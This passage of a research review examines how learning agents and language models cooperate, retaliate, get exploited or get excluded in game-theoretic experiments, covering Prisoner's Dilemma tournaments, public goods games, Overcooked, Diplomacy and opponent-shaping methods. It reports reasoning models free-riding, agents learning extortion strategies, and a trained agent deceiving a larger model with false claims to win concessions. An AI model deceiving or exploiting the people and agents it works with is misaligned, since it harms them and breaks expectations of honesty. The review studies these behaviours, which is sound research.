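Some language models do retaliate, and they don't seem easy to exploit. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered models in a tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against 240 strategies that researchers have devised since the 1980s. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round. The models did at least as well as the best of these strategies, such as tit-for-tat. They tended to start by cooperating, to answer defection with defection, and to forgive. They cooperated less with strategies that defected often.

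The models also appear to have exploited others. Tit-for-tat never finishes a game ahead, because it never defects more often than its opponent. The models won games steadily, so they must have defected against co-players who were still cooperating. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models often chose such gains over lasting cooperation.

The study contradicts itself on whether the models adapted to a change of opponent faster or more slowly than people did, and only ten people took part. Some of its numbers are also inconsistent. Mutual cooperation earns 3 points a round and exploiting a cooperator earns 5. The study gives the AI player an average of 4.25 against an opponent with a fixed strategy, which would require exploiting that opponent in more than 60 per cent of rounds, but the same table shows the AI player cooperating 81 per cent of the time. The finding that language models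 can retaliate is believable, but the exact scores are not a good basis for ranking them against people.

Other models defect without provocation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put in a common pot. The program multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. With all seven in one group, each token contributed returned only 0.23 tokens to its contributor, though it produced 1.6 for the group. Agents could also join a version of the game where they could pay to reward or punish one another.

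The prompts gave the models no goal. None of the models that answer without first reasoning at length ever free-rode, which the researchers define as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. Llama-3.3-70B, one of these models, contributed 18.7 on average. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini free-rode 69 per cent of the time and o1-preview 51 per cent, although the o1-preview figure comes from a single run. Reasoning didn't always lead to free-riding, since o3-mini on its medium setting never free-rode and contributed about 11 tokens. All these models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

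These results count against the idea that assistants are too kind by default. The reasoning models had also gone through post-training, and some of them still worked out that they would earn more by contributing nothing. Li and colleagues found a milder change in the same direction in their survey. Turning on reasoning reduced the benevolence bias in all three model families they tested.

Because every group consisted of copies of one model, the experiment didn't show what would happen if free-riders and contributors met. If all seven members put in 20 tokens, each gets back 32. If one keeps its tokens, each member gets back 27.4, so the free-rider ends with 47.4 and the others end with 4.6 less than if all had contributed. People in a similar experiment dealt with free-riders mainly by punishing them. The models that cooperated best mostly gave rewards and rarely punished anyone, and GPT-4o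 never did, perhaps because their groups had no free-riders. Whether these models can be exploited depends on whether they would start punishing if a reasoning model joined them, which the experiment didn't test.

### Training or instructions

A short instruction can affect how a language model plays far more than its training seems to. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) ran a three-player public goods game in which each agent chose whether to contribute. When the prompt gave the agents a selfish personality, Claude 3.5 Haiku cooperated about 2 per cent of the time, Mistral Large about 1 per cent and GPT-4o never. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the 2 per cent is a trace of cooperative training that resisted the prompt, but a rate that low is stronger evidence of how little resisted. With a cooperative personality, GPT-4o contributed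 much more often when prompted in English than in Vietnamese, though its training was the same.

In the survey experiment, by contrast, the three models tested scored at or above the human average on helping others and avoiding harm, even when given descriptions of antisocial and selfish respondents. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that it can be easy to get a model to make selfish moves even when it is hard to get it to express selfish attitudes, which is another reason not to infer exploitability from a questionnaire.

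Huynh and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise four standard strategies in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and applied it to language models. Among the games it could classify with confidence, always cooperating accounted for 32 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's play and 26 per cent of GPT-4o's and Mistral Large's. These figures may overstate how often a co-player could exploit the models, because tit-for-tat also cooperates in every round if the co-player never defects. Some of these games may therefore come from a model that would have retaliated if its co-player had defected.

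The contract experiment is still the best evidence that cooperative training itself causes exploitation, because its agents had the same design and differed only in their rewards and partners. An equivalent experiment with language models would post-train one base model in two different ways, give both versions the same instructions, and test them against opponents that look for weaknesses. The shop, the surveys and the public goods games each lack at least one of these elements. On present evidence, instructions and ordinary strategic mistakes could account for most of the exploitation of language models. Training for helpfulness probably contributes too, but how much is unknown. Instructions are also the easiest thing to change, although Claudius gave away its stock despite being instructed to make a profit.

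## Whether they are left out by humans and other agents

An agent can avoid being exploited and still do badly if nobody works with it. Cooperative training might cause this if the agent learns habits that people don't share, if it gives way so readily that it never gets its turn, or if people and other agents choose other partners.

### Habits that people don't share

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that an unfamiliar co-player causes more trouble in a cooperative game than in a competitive one. In their example, an agent moves first and a human second. In the zero-sum version, the agent picks the branch where it expects 3 points, and it gets 7 if the human makes a mistake. In the shared-reward version, it picks the branch where the best joint result is 8, but if the human makes a mistake, both get 1, the lowest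 payoff in the game. An agent that expects its partner to play perfectly, or to play as it does, therefore risks much more in the cooperative game.

The researchers tested this in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which both cooks earn 20 points whenever either serves an onion soup. They used recordings of people playing together to build a program that imitated human play, then trained an agent to cook with it. They trained other agents through self-play or in a population of similar agents. Sixty people then each played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the imitation of human play scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two.

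Agents that had trained only with each other tended not to adapt to their human partners. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept colliding with anyone going the other way until that person moved aside. In another kitchen, they used only the top pot, and waited beside it while their human partner filled the bottom one. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people partly made up for this by learning what the agents would do, since the differences were smaller with people than with a simulated human partner.

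These agents worked poorly with people, but the experiment doesn't show that a shared reward was the cause, because every agent had one, including the agent that did best. The agents differed in whom they had practised with. Nobody could leave the kitchen or pick a different partner, so the low scores measure poor teamwork rather than exclusion.

### Better partners without competition

Recordings of people are expensive to collect, and later work found that agents could learn to fit in with people without using any. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 self-play agents separately, so that they could settle on different habits. They saved a copy of each at the start of training, when it was still unskilled, another when it reached half its final score, and a third at the end. They then trained a new agent to work with all of these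 copies. The copies no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

In a study with 114 people, this agent scored higher than agents trained through self-play, in a population, or with an imitation of human play, and people preferred it as a partner. Practice with weak players was important. In tests with a simulated human, the agent and its partner delivered 10.6 soups on average, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with the fully trained copies.

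Training with varied partners doesn't prepare an agent for everything a person might want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent of the same kind whose partner preferred to cook with tomatoes. The agent ignored this and added onions to the tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. None of its training partners had liked tomatoes more than the score justified. The paper recommends including such preferences among the training partners, even when they lower the score.

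Two other experiments suggest that the problem depends on the kitchen and that adapting isn't the only solution. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), 130 students played with agents trained with several methods. Most agents did about equally well in the simplest kitchen. In another kitchen, one agent did well with people because it always went anticlockwise, which made it easy to work around. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained with deliberately different conventions scored higher with people in the ring-shaped kitchen than an expert human partner did. That result comes from 25 people and only narrowly passes the usual test of statistical significance, so it is weak evidence that agents can be better partners than experts.

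All these agents trained on shared rewards and became better partners without any competition. In this game at least, agents seem to fit in poorly with people because their experience is narrow rather than because they lack rivals.

### Diplomacy with and without human data

Exclusion can do more harm in Diplomacy, where a player without allies rarely gets far. Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) studied a version in which players can't send messages and must signal their intentions through their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes their agent DORA, which learned entirely through self-play. In a two-player version, where there is nobody to ally with, DORA beat top human players, averaging 78 per cent of the points over 26 games after an adjustment to reduce the effect of luck.

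The results were different in the seven-player game, where an equal share of the points is one-seventh, or 14.3 per cent. A single DORA playing six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games, scored 11.0 per cent, while a single SearchBot playing six DORAs scored 1.1 per cent. Bakhtin and colleagues then trained DORA again from a different random starting point. When one version played six copies of the other, it scored 7.5 or 3.2 per cent, depending on which was alone. So agents trained in the same way can fit in as badly with each other as with players that imitate people.

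The rules help explain this, because a unit can support an ally's attack only if its order exactly matches the ally's move. Each group of agents can settle on its own choices, as in MacQueen and Wright's matching game, and a newcomer who chooses differently is of little use as an ally.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, the same team (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tried to keep an agent's habits close to human ones. Their agent, Diplodocus, still learned through self-play, but its planning weighed the expected score against a penalty for straying from a model of human play. The penalty varied in size, so the agent practised with some players who stuck closely to human habits and others who mostly pursued points. The table compares two versions of Diplodocus with earlier agents in games against a mixed population of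 agents built on human play.

| Agent | Use of human play in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point, and source of candidate moves throughout self-play | 20% |
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty for straying, throughout | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Smaller penalty for some players, throughout | 29% |

Starting from human play helped little if self-play then made the agent play less like humans. The agents also differ in other details of training, but this pattern is what one would expect if shared habits matter.

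The researchers also entered four agents in a tournament with 62 people. Each agent played 50 games, always as the only agent among six people. Diplodocus-High averaged 27 per cent and ranked first among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13 per cent and ranked 32nd. That is close to an equal share among seven players, so people evidently didn't exclude DORA altogether.

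Three experts who reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which thought poorly of DORA as an ally. One wrote that it had "a habit of annoying many players and doing badly as a result". It attacked too many neighbours at once and seemed to play as if they wouldn't hold a grudge. It also made obvious tactical mistakes, so poor diplomacy doesn't explain all of its low score.

A high score didn't guarantee popularity either. All three experts named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with, but one said he would least like to work with Diplodocus-High, the tournament's winner, because it seemed "very much in it for itself".

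Players in the tournament knew that each game included an agent, but not which player it was. Bakhtin and colleagues kept the players anonymous partly because people might otherwise have joined forces to eliminate the agent, if only because it was a convenient common target. The results therefore show how well an agent's play fits in with people's play, but not whether people would ally with a player they knew was a machine.

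DORA trained to pursue its own share of the points in Diplomacy, so it doesn't show what happens to an agent trained to cooperate. Diplomacy as normally scored can't test training on a shared reward, because the seven players' scores always add up to the same total. An agent rewarded with that total would earn the same whatever it did, and would have nothing to learn from.

### Giving way at the junction

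An agent might also know other people's habits well and still lose out because it always lets them go first. Dafoe and colleagues mention self-driving cars that performed well among other autonomous vehicles but struggled with assertive human drivers, who might only inch forward at a junction.

A small example shows how a shared reward could contribute to this. Suppose two cars reach a junction together. A car that crosses while the other waits gets 1 point, and a car that waits gets 0. If both go, they crash and lose 10 points each. The agent thinks the other driver will go with probability *p*, and it gives that driver's payoff a social weight of λ. Its expected rewards are then

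going: (1 − *p*) − 10(1 + λ)*p*

waiting: λ*p*

Going is better if *p*, the agent's estimate of the chance that the other driver will go, is below 1/(11(1 + λ)). A selfish agent (λ = 0) goes if *p* is below about 9 per cent. An agent with λ = 1 goes only if *p* is below about 4.5 per cent, because it also counts the other driver's injuries as a loss and the other driver's crossing as a gain. If the other driver inches forward and this raises *p* from 3 to 7 per cent, the agent with λ = 1 would stop but the selfish agent would still go.

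If every driver in a line does this, the agent with λ = 1 never crosses. This doesn't lower its reward, because somebody gets a point each time, but its passenger is presumably worse off.

But the penalty for a crash has a much larger effect in this example than concern for the other driver. If the penalty is 100 points instead of 10, even a selfish agent waits unless it estimates less than a 1 per cent chance that the other driver will go. A designer has good reason to make a car that careful, whatever weight it gives to other people's convenience. Dafoe and colleagues don't say what rewards the cars had trained on, and the cars may also have done well among other autonomous vehicles because they had learned conventions that people don't follow. The example shows that machines can lose out to assertive people, but it is poor evidence that cooperative training is the cause.

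Results from Overcooked are evidence against any general link between a shared reward and giving way to others. The self-play agents were rewarded only for the joint score, yet the people playing with them had to step aside.

### When agents choose their partners

In the kitchens and at the junction, players have to deal with whoever is there. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) studies selfish agents that choose their partners. In each round, every agent saw what the others had done in their last game and picked one to play a Prisoner's Dilemma with. The chosen agent couldn't refuse. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0.

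When the program paired agents at random, they all learned to defect. When they could choose partners, they also defected at first, but after about 2,500 episodes they had learned to look for partners who had just cooperated, initially mostly to exploit them. Cooperators therefore got more games, and some agents learned a form of tit-for-tat, copying a partner's last move even if that move was against someone else. After about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation. The selfish agents had learned to cooperate conditionally because agents with a record of defecting lost partners.

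Agents here chose unconditional cooperators most often until tit-for-tat became common, then spread their choices more evenly. This is the opposite of what would be expected if agents avoided unconditional cooperators. Being chosen often helped unconditional cooperators little early on, because many of the agents that chose them did so in order to defect. Once there were enough tit-for-tat players to restrain the defectors, unconditional cooperators earned the most on average.

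By contrast, other agents were less likely to choose a tit-for-tat player in the round after it punished a defector, because it punished by defecting and they could see only its latest move. Unconditional cooperators benefited from this punishment while other agents only ever saw them cooperate.

Some features of the game helped unconditional cooperators. An exploited cooperator got 0, the same as if nobody had chosen it, so being chosen by defectors did not lower its score. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where the victim loses half a point, each of those games would have left it worse off. Agents also could not tell from the one-move record which cooperators would retaliate. With a longer record, defectors could have picked out the ones that never did, and others could have distinguished justified punishment from unprovoked defection. The experiment is therefore good evidence against exclusion,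 but it may understate how much an unconditional cooperator would suffer from being the most popular partner.

### Which agents people want to play with

*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) studied people's choices in Coins, a game in which two players of different colours collect coins of both colours. In the standard version, a player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Both do best if each collects only coins of their own colour.

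The researchers trained selfish and prosocial agents through self-play, without human data. The selfish agents learned from their own points, while training encouraged the prosocial ones to keep their points even with the co-player's. The selfish agents took every coin they could, and the prosocial agents learned to avoid coins of the other colour. The researchers also made a clumsy version of each by having the program override half its moves.

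In the first two studies, 200 people played with all four agents and said which they preferred. They preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish ones, and the clumsy selfish agent to the skilful one. People rated the prosocial agents as much warmer, and these ratings predicted their preferences better than their own scores in the game did. Competence counted slightly against an agent, perhaps because a skilful player leaves fewer coins for its partner.

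People may not act on the preferences they state, so in a third study 301 people each played one game with an agent and then chose whether to play the next with the same agent or alone. Each extra point of perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds that they would stay with the agent, while perceived competence made no clear difference. This study's version of the game also gave people 2 points whenever the agent took a coin of its own colour, so they had a financial reason to keep a prosocial partner. But warmth still helped predict their choice after the researchers controlled for their scores.

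Participants' comments suggest that some people both liked the prosocial agents and took advantage of them. One found an agent "easy to pick on" but claimed not to have done so, and another admitted stealing coins because it was easy and felt bad about it. McKee and colleagues note that this guilt seems to conflict with Karpus and colleagues' finding that people are keen to exploit a benevolent machine. The two are compatible if some people exploit a generous partner but still want to keep it, in which case such agents would be more likely to be exploited than excluded.

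This study is the closest of these experiments to a test of whether cooperative training itself leads to exclusion, and it found the opposite. Its agents had different rewards but were trained by the same method. None of the other experiments shows exclusion that can be attributed to training only for cooperation rather than to self-play, a lack of human data or simple caution.

People in the study could keep their partner or play alone, but they couldn't exchange a prosocial agent for one that cooperates and also stands up for itself. Someone who wants an ally against a third party, or an agent to negotiate for them, might well prefer the second kind. Testing this would require letting people choose between the two in a game where their payoff depends on their partner's willingness to resist others.

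## Whether varied payoffs or varied co-players teach robust cooperation

An agent that cooperates with partners who cooperate, and stops when they don't, would be hard to exploit and still worth having as a partner, but training one is difficult. Designers can vary the payoffs, so that agents face different mixtures of common interest and conflict, or they can vary the co-players. Experiments so far give more support to varying the co-players, though not every kind of variety works, and some of the resulting agents cooperate only with players who can retaliate.

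### Why two selfish learners end up defecting

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, defecting earns an agent half a point more in the current round, so two selfish agents that start a repeated game by choosing at random both learn to defect more often.

Cooperating would benefit the agent if the co-player reciprocated. Let *r* be how much more likely the co-player is to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after it defects. By cooperating, the agent loses 0.5 points now. The co-player's cooperation is worth 1.5 points to the agent, so the agent gains 1.5 × *r* points in the next round, on average. If the game is almost certain to continue, cooperation is therefore better when *r* is above 1/3.

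Tit-for-tat has an *r* of 1. Two agents that start by choosing at random have an *r* of 0, and neither learns to raise it, because retaliation benefits an agent by changing what the co-player does later, and ordinary reinforcement learning treats the co-player as a fixed part of the environment. Once both defect, an agent that cooperates alone loses half a point.

Language models start with more cooperative habits but can lose them in the same way. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves, using ordinary reinforcement learning. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the moves renamed A and B, every model at first scored higher than it would have by always defecting, then drifted towards defection. Training agents on a game with joint gains is therefore not enough to teach them to achieve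 those gains.

### A pool of learners and fixed strategies

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk et al., 2026) kept the payoffs the same and varied the co-players. Its agents played 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which a player who cooperated lost 1 point and the other player gained 2. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agent had to work out from the moves alone which kind of co-player it had.

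The researchers tried two learning methods, a standard algorithm called advantage actor-critic (A2C) and Predictive Policy Improvement. In the second, a network learns to predict moves and rewards, and the agent uses it to simulate the next 15 rounds before each move. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

Playing against the fixed strategies taught the learners to find out how a co-player behaves and adapt to it during the game, not that most fixed strategies reward cooperation. With these payoffs, cooperating is the better choice only if *r* is above 1/2. If the fixed strategies responded only to the learner's last move, just one in eight would meet this condition. They actually responded to their own last move as well, which changes the exact share, but defection must often have been the best reply.

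When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, the agents learned to defect. They also learned to defect when the fixed strategies stayed but each agent was told whom it was facing, including the exact probabilities of any fixed strategy. An agent with this information can learn a separate way of playing against each kind of co-player. It no longer has to adapt to other learners during a game, so two such agents facing each other are back in the position of ordinary selfish learners.

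This is good evidence that uncertainty about the co-player matters, at least in this game. The comparison for Predictive Policy Improvement is confounded, because removing the fixed strategies also changed the games that the network first learned to predict. But A2C, which had no such preparation, also collapsed into defection.

Agents from this pool should also cope with a constant defector, because they have practised finding the best reply to fixed strategies, and the best reply to constant defection is to defect. Part-way through training, they defected heavily once they had identified a co-player as a fixed strategy unlike tit-for-tat.

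### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

Adapting to a co-player has a cost, because the co-player can take advantage of how the agent adapts. McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, build on a discovery that William Press and Freeman Dyson published in 2012. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one player can fix a relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other does. An extortion strategy enforces

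extortioner's payoff − P = χ × (co-player's payoff − P),

where P is the payoff for mutual defection and χ is a number above 1. Here P is 0, so an extortioner with χ = 2 always gets twice what its co-player gets.

One strategy that does this cooperates with probability 0.8 if both players cooperated in the previous round, 0.5 if only the co-player did, 0.3 if only the extortioner did, and 0 if neither did. Over a long game, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

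| How often the co-player cooperates | Extortioner | Co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time, at random | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Always | 1.14 | 0.57 |

A co-player that adapts to this extortion strategy learns to cooperate, because it earns more whenever it cooperates more. It ends up with 0.57 points a round instead of the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation, while the extortioner gets 1.14.

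Weis and colleagues believe this vulnerability leads their agents to cooperate, and they tested the steps separately. They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to find the best reply within a single game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort the frozen one. When they trained two such extortioners against each other, both became more cooperative.

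The last step is surprising, since McAvoy and colleagues note that two extortioners end up defecting. Two copies of the strategy above would do that, because neither cooperates again once both have defected. But if an extortioner that is still learning cooperates once after mutual defection, it loses half a point, and the other cooperates in the next round with probability 0.5, which is worth 0.75 points on average. Each extortioner therefore gains by cooperating more. This explains why the two would leave mutual defection, but not why they would end up cooperating fully.

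The experiments support the last step better for Predictive Policy Improvement than for A2C. With Predictive Policy Improvement, pairs of extortioners moved steadily towards cooperation. With A2C, they did so at first, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection. The A2C agents had also exploited their victim more irregularly, earning about 1.25 points a round compared with about 0.9, so they may have learned something more complicated than extortion.

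The explanation comes from Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. Their "learning-aware" agents observe a co-player over many consecutive games, so they can see it learn. Groups of only these agents stayed in mutual defection. When the groups also included naive learners, which consider only the current game, the learning-aware agents extorted the naive ones and cooperated with each other. The learning-aware agents needed to see only a co-player's moves, not its network or learning rule, but they had to train on many complete histories of other agents learning. Weis and colleagues achieved a similar result without dividing the agents into two kinds of learner.

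### Changing what agents want or what defection costs

A designer can also create variety by giving agents different preferences. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, described each agent's preference as an angle. The actual angle at any moment is

θ = arctan(average reward of the others ÷ agent's own reward).

Each agent had a target angle, and its training reward was its own reward minus a penalty for the distance between the target and θ. With a target of 0°, the penalty is zero when the agent gets all the reward. With a target of 45°, it is zero when rewards are equal, and with a target of 90°, it is zero when the others get everything. Unlike the social weight λ, the angle depends only on how the rewards are divided, so an agent with a target of 45° has no penalty even if everyone gets equally little.

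The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. In HarvestPatch, players pick apples from patches that never recover if someone takes the last apple. In Cleanup, apples grow only if players leave the orchard to clean a river. The table gives the group's total reward and an equality score, which is 1 when everyone receives the same reward.

| Population | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
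|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

The agents at 90° were all trained to prefer that others get the apples, so most specialised in helping and a few did most of the eating. McKee and colleagues conclude that varied populations avoid this problem and produce agents with more general skills. In HarvestPatch, the median agent's reward was 27.8 in varied populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 in varied populations and 4.2 in uniform ones.

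However, the experiment doesn't clearly separate the effect of variety from the effect of the average preference. The best varied populations averaged 75°, which may simply be a good preference for these games, and the researchers trained no uniform population at 75° for comparison. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, total reward differed only slightly. Among the varied populations, a wider spread of preferences helped slightly in HarvestPatch when the average was high, and made no clear difference in Cleanup.

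An agent must know everyone's rewards during training to calculate the angle. The study didn't test the agents against defectors from outside their population, but the agents' preferences suggest they would be easy to exploit. An agent with a target of 75° reaches it when the others get about 3.7 times as much as it does, so a free-rider who takes more than a fair share may move the agent closer to its target.

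Fines can also change the incentives. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, worked out how large they must be in a public goods game with five players. Each player can put 1 point into a pot, which the program triples and divides equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its point and so loses 0.4. If the other four players each fine anyone who keeps the point, contributing becomes worthwhile once each fine is above 0.1. In their simulations, fines of 0.3 produced full cooperation even when imposing them took a lot from the punisher's own score, while fines of 0.2 did so only when imposing them took fairly little.

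The agents in this study estimated which of a co-player's actions would hurt them most, and a formula then set the fine. They needed to see the co-player's actions but not its network or learning rule. Several other kinds of learning agent failed to learn to punish effectively when the researchers simply gave them an extra move for it. This is more evidence that changing the payoffs isn't enough. The formula also lowers the fines when they aren't working, so an agent stops wasting points on a persistent defector, but the defector then escapes punishment.

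### Learning to influence a learner

Opponent shaping makes an agent account for how it affects what its co-player learns. The best-known early method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), from 2018. An ordinary learner assumes that its co-player will stay the same, whereas LOLA calculates the co-player's next learning step and estimates the agent's reward after that step.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this gives the agent a reason to raise *r*. If it reciprocates strongly enough, the co-player's next step will move towards cooperation, and each extra act of cooperation is worth 1.5 points to the agent. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat this way. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat loses points only in the first round.

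Meulemans and colleagues found that two LOLA agents cooperate if they predict only a few of each other's learning steps, but if they predict many, each tries to extort the other and both score badly. LOLA also requires access to the co-player's network and learning rule, or a model of them. The computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

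Advantage Alignment needs less information. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than what the player would normally expect in the same position. Leaving out the discounting of older rounds, the method replaces the agent's own advantage with

own advantage + β × co-player's advantage × sum of own recent advantages,

where β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose β is 1, and defecting now would gain the agent 0.5 and cost the co-player 1.5. If the agent has recently done well, with advantages adding up to 1, the result is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so it learns not to defect. If it has recently done badly, with a sum of −1, the result is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so it learns to defect. The agent therefore learns to return good treatment and punish bad treatment.

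*Learning Robust Social Strategies* applied this method to a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one of its games, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other player values each at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their requests.

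If both ask for everything, each gets five coins a round, worth 27.5 points on average. If they tell the truth and always give the coins to whoever values them more, each averages 50 points. The table compares three ways of training the same model. The selfish opponent is a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize its own score.

| Training | Score with a copy of itself | Score against selfish opponent | Selfish opponent's score |
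|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Shared reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

This study trains one language model on different rewards and compares the results, which is close to the experiment missing from the evidence on whether cooperative training causes exploitation. The model trained on a shared reward did best with copies of itself, but the selfish model exploited it badly. The model trained with Advantage Alignment gained less from cooperation but lost almost nothing to the selfish model. However, the selfish model had trained against copies of itself and hadn't learned to look for weaknesses in either of the other models.

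In a further test, an agent trained to exploit OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, learned to make false claims, such as that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted proposals based on them. The same kind of training against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent produced cooperation instead, because that agent retaliated and cooperating earned more than trying to cheat it. Prompting an untrained model to play in the style of tit-for-tat produced reciprocity in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not reliable cooperation in the games about dividing items.

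These experiments also show that varied co-players aren't always enough to teach cooperation. The agents sometimes trained with earlier versions of themselves, but without Advantage Alignment's added term, every run still ended in greedy play, perhaps because a greedy agent's earlier versions offer few examples of reciprocity. Variety did help agents that had the added term. In a game of dividing hats, books and balls, those agents averaged 111 points if they also trained with earlier versions of themselves. Otherwise they averaged 83, about the same as greedy players.

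Advantage Alignment requires information about how well the co-player is doing, but only during training. Once trained, the agent has no more information than any other player. Training is also unreliable. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs using the same settings on another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text.

### Keeping a running account

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, built reciprocity into the reward instead. Their agents, Reciprocators, keep a running balance with each co-player. The balance rises when the co-player's action helps the agent more than the co-player's usual behaviour would, and falls when the agent's own action does the same for the co-player. The agent receives an extra reward equal to the balance multiplied by the effect of its next action on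 the co-player.

Suppose both players usually cooperate half the time. Cooperating then gives the other player 0.75 points more than usual, and defecting gives 0.75 less. If the Reciprocator cooperates and the co-player defects, the balance becomes −0.75 − 0.75 = −1.5. Defecting in the next round brings the Reciprocator an extra reward of −1.5 × −0.75, or about 1.1, and cooperating brings a penalty of the same size. If the Reciprocator does defect and the co-player cooperates, the balance returns to zero and the Reciprocator has no further reason to punish.

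The Reciprocator has to see everyone's actions and rewards while it learns, but it doesn't need to know how its co-player learns. Zhou and colleagues tested it in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where scores near −1 indicate cooperation and scores near −2 indicate defection. Two naive learners playing each other scored −1.98 each. When a Reciprocator played a naive learner, they scored −1.03 and −1.06 respectively, so the Reciprocator had taught its partner to cooperate and hardly taken advantage of it. MFOS, a more elaborate shaping method that practises against the same learner many times, scored −0.65 against a naive learner, which scored −1.88. Against a Reciprocator, MFOS had only a small advantage, −0.98 to −1.06.

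A co-player that always defects should weaken this mechanism. The balance compares each action with the co-player's usual behaviour, so as the Reciprocator learns to predict defection, each new defection counts for less. The Reciprocator would then become an ordinary selfish learner and learn to defect too, so it would be protected by its ordinary reward rather than the reciprocal one. This is a prediction from the formula, as the main experiments didn't include a constant defector.

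### Tying the two payoffs together

McAvoy and colleagues use the mathematics of extortion to enforce fairness. Setting χ to 1 in the formula makes the two players' average payoffs equal. Tit-for-tat achieves this in a long Prisoner's Dilemma, because the number of times each player exploits the other can differ by at most one. A co-player that wants to raise its own payoff then has to raise the agent's too, so the mixed-motive game becomes a cooperative one for the co-player.

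They introduce a way to learn such strategies in games whose state changes from round to round. The agent, which they call an enforcer, is trained to reduce the error in an equation linking each round to the next, rather than to score highly. If the equation always holds, the players' average payoffs are equal. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an enforcer trained against 100 random strategies, one after another, learned a strategy very similar to tit-for-tat.

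It also found sensible goals in a game with two levels of cooperation. Mild cooperation costs a player 1 point and gives the other 3, while full cooperation costs 2.5 and gives 4. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate mildly and 1.5 if both cooperate fully. Because the enforcer keeps the payoffs equal, a selfish co-player earns the most by steering both players to mild cooperation, the better outcome for the pair.

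An enforcer has to know both players' payoffs and how the game moves from one state to the next, but not how its co-player thinks or learns. It can't be exploited for long, because a defector that lowers the enforcer's payoff lowers its own too. But the enforcer can't raise the payoffs by itself, so if the co-player keeps defecting, both get the low payoff for mutual defection. Even a selfish co-player may fail to find the best outcome. In a version where only occasional rounds carried any payoff, some selfish learners made little progress although the enforcer had given them the right incentives.

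Equal payoffs are also a reasonable target only when the players are in similar positions and their payoffs are comparable. McAvoy and colleagues restrict their study to games where the players could swap places. A landlord and a tenant, or a small supplier and a large manufacturer, would first have to agree on what counts as an equal outcome.

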